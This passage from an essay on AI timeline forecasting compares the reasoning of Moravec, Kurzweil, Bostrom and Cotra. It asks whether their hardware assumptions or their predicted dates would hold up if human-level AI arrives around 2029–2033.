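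Moravec's claim about access to hardware passes the test better than his date does. If learning had required much more computation, researchers with cheap computers would have made slower progress until they got faster ones, as the claim implies. But the claim is only about the pace of progress. To get a date from it, he had to estimate how much hardware would be enough, and he used the speed of one brain. His reasoning fails at that step, even if human-level AI arrives when he expected.

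Kurzweil could be right about the date even though his hardware forecast was wrong. If a machine passes the Turing test under the terms of his bet by 2029, it will probably do so before $1,000 buys the 2e16 operations per second on which he based his argument, and its developer will have spent far more than $1,000. Bostrom's hardware dates, by contrast, were accurate, but he expected the software to come from neuroscience and doubted the training method that developers later used. Superhuman AI by 2033 would confirm his date and his view of hardware but contradict his account of how researchers would get there.

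Cotra's forecast accounts for the compute needed for training, so a larger requirement moves her date later and a larger budget moves it earlier. But her median was 2052, so if a transformative system arrives around 2030, Moravec's less complete calculation will have been closer.
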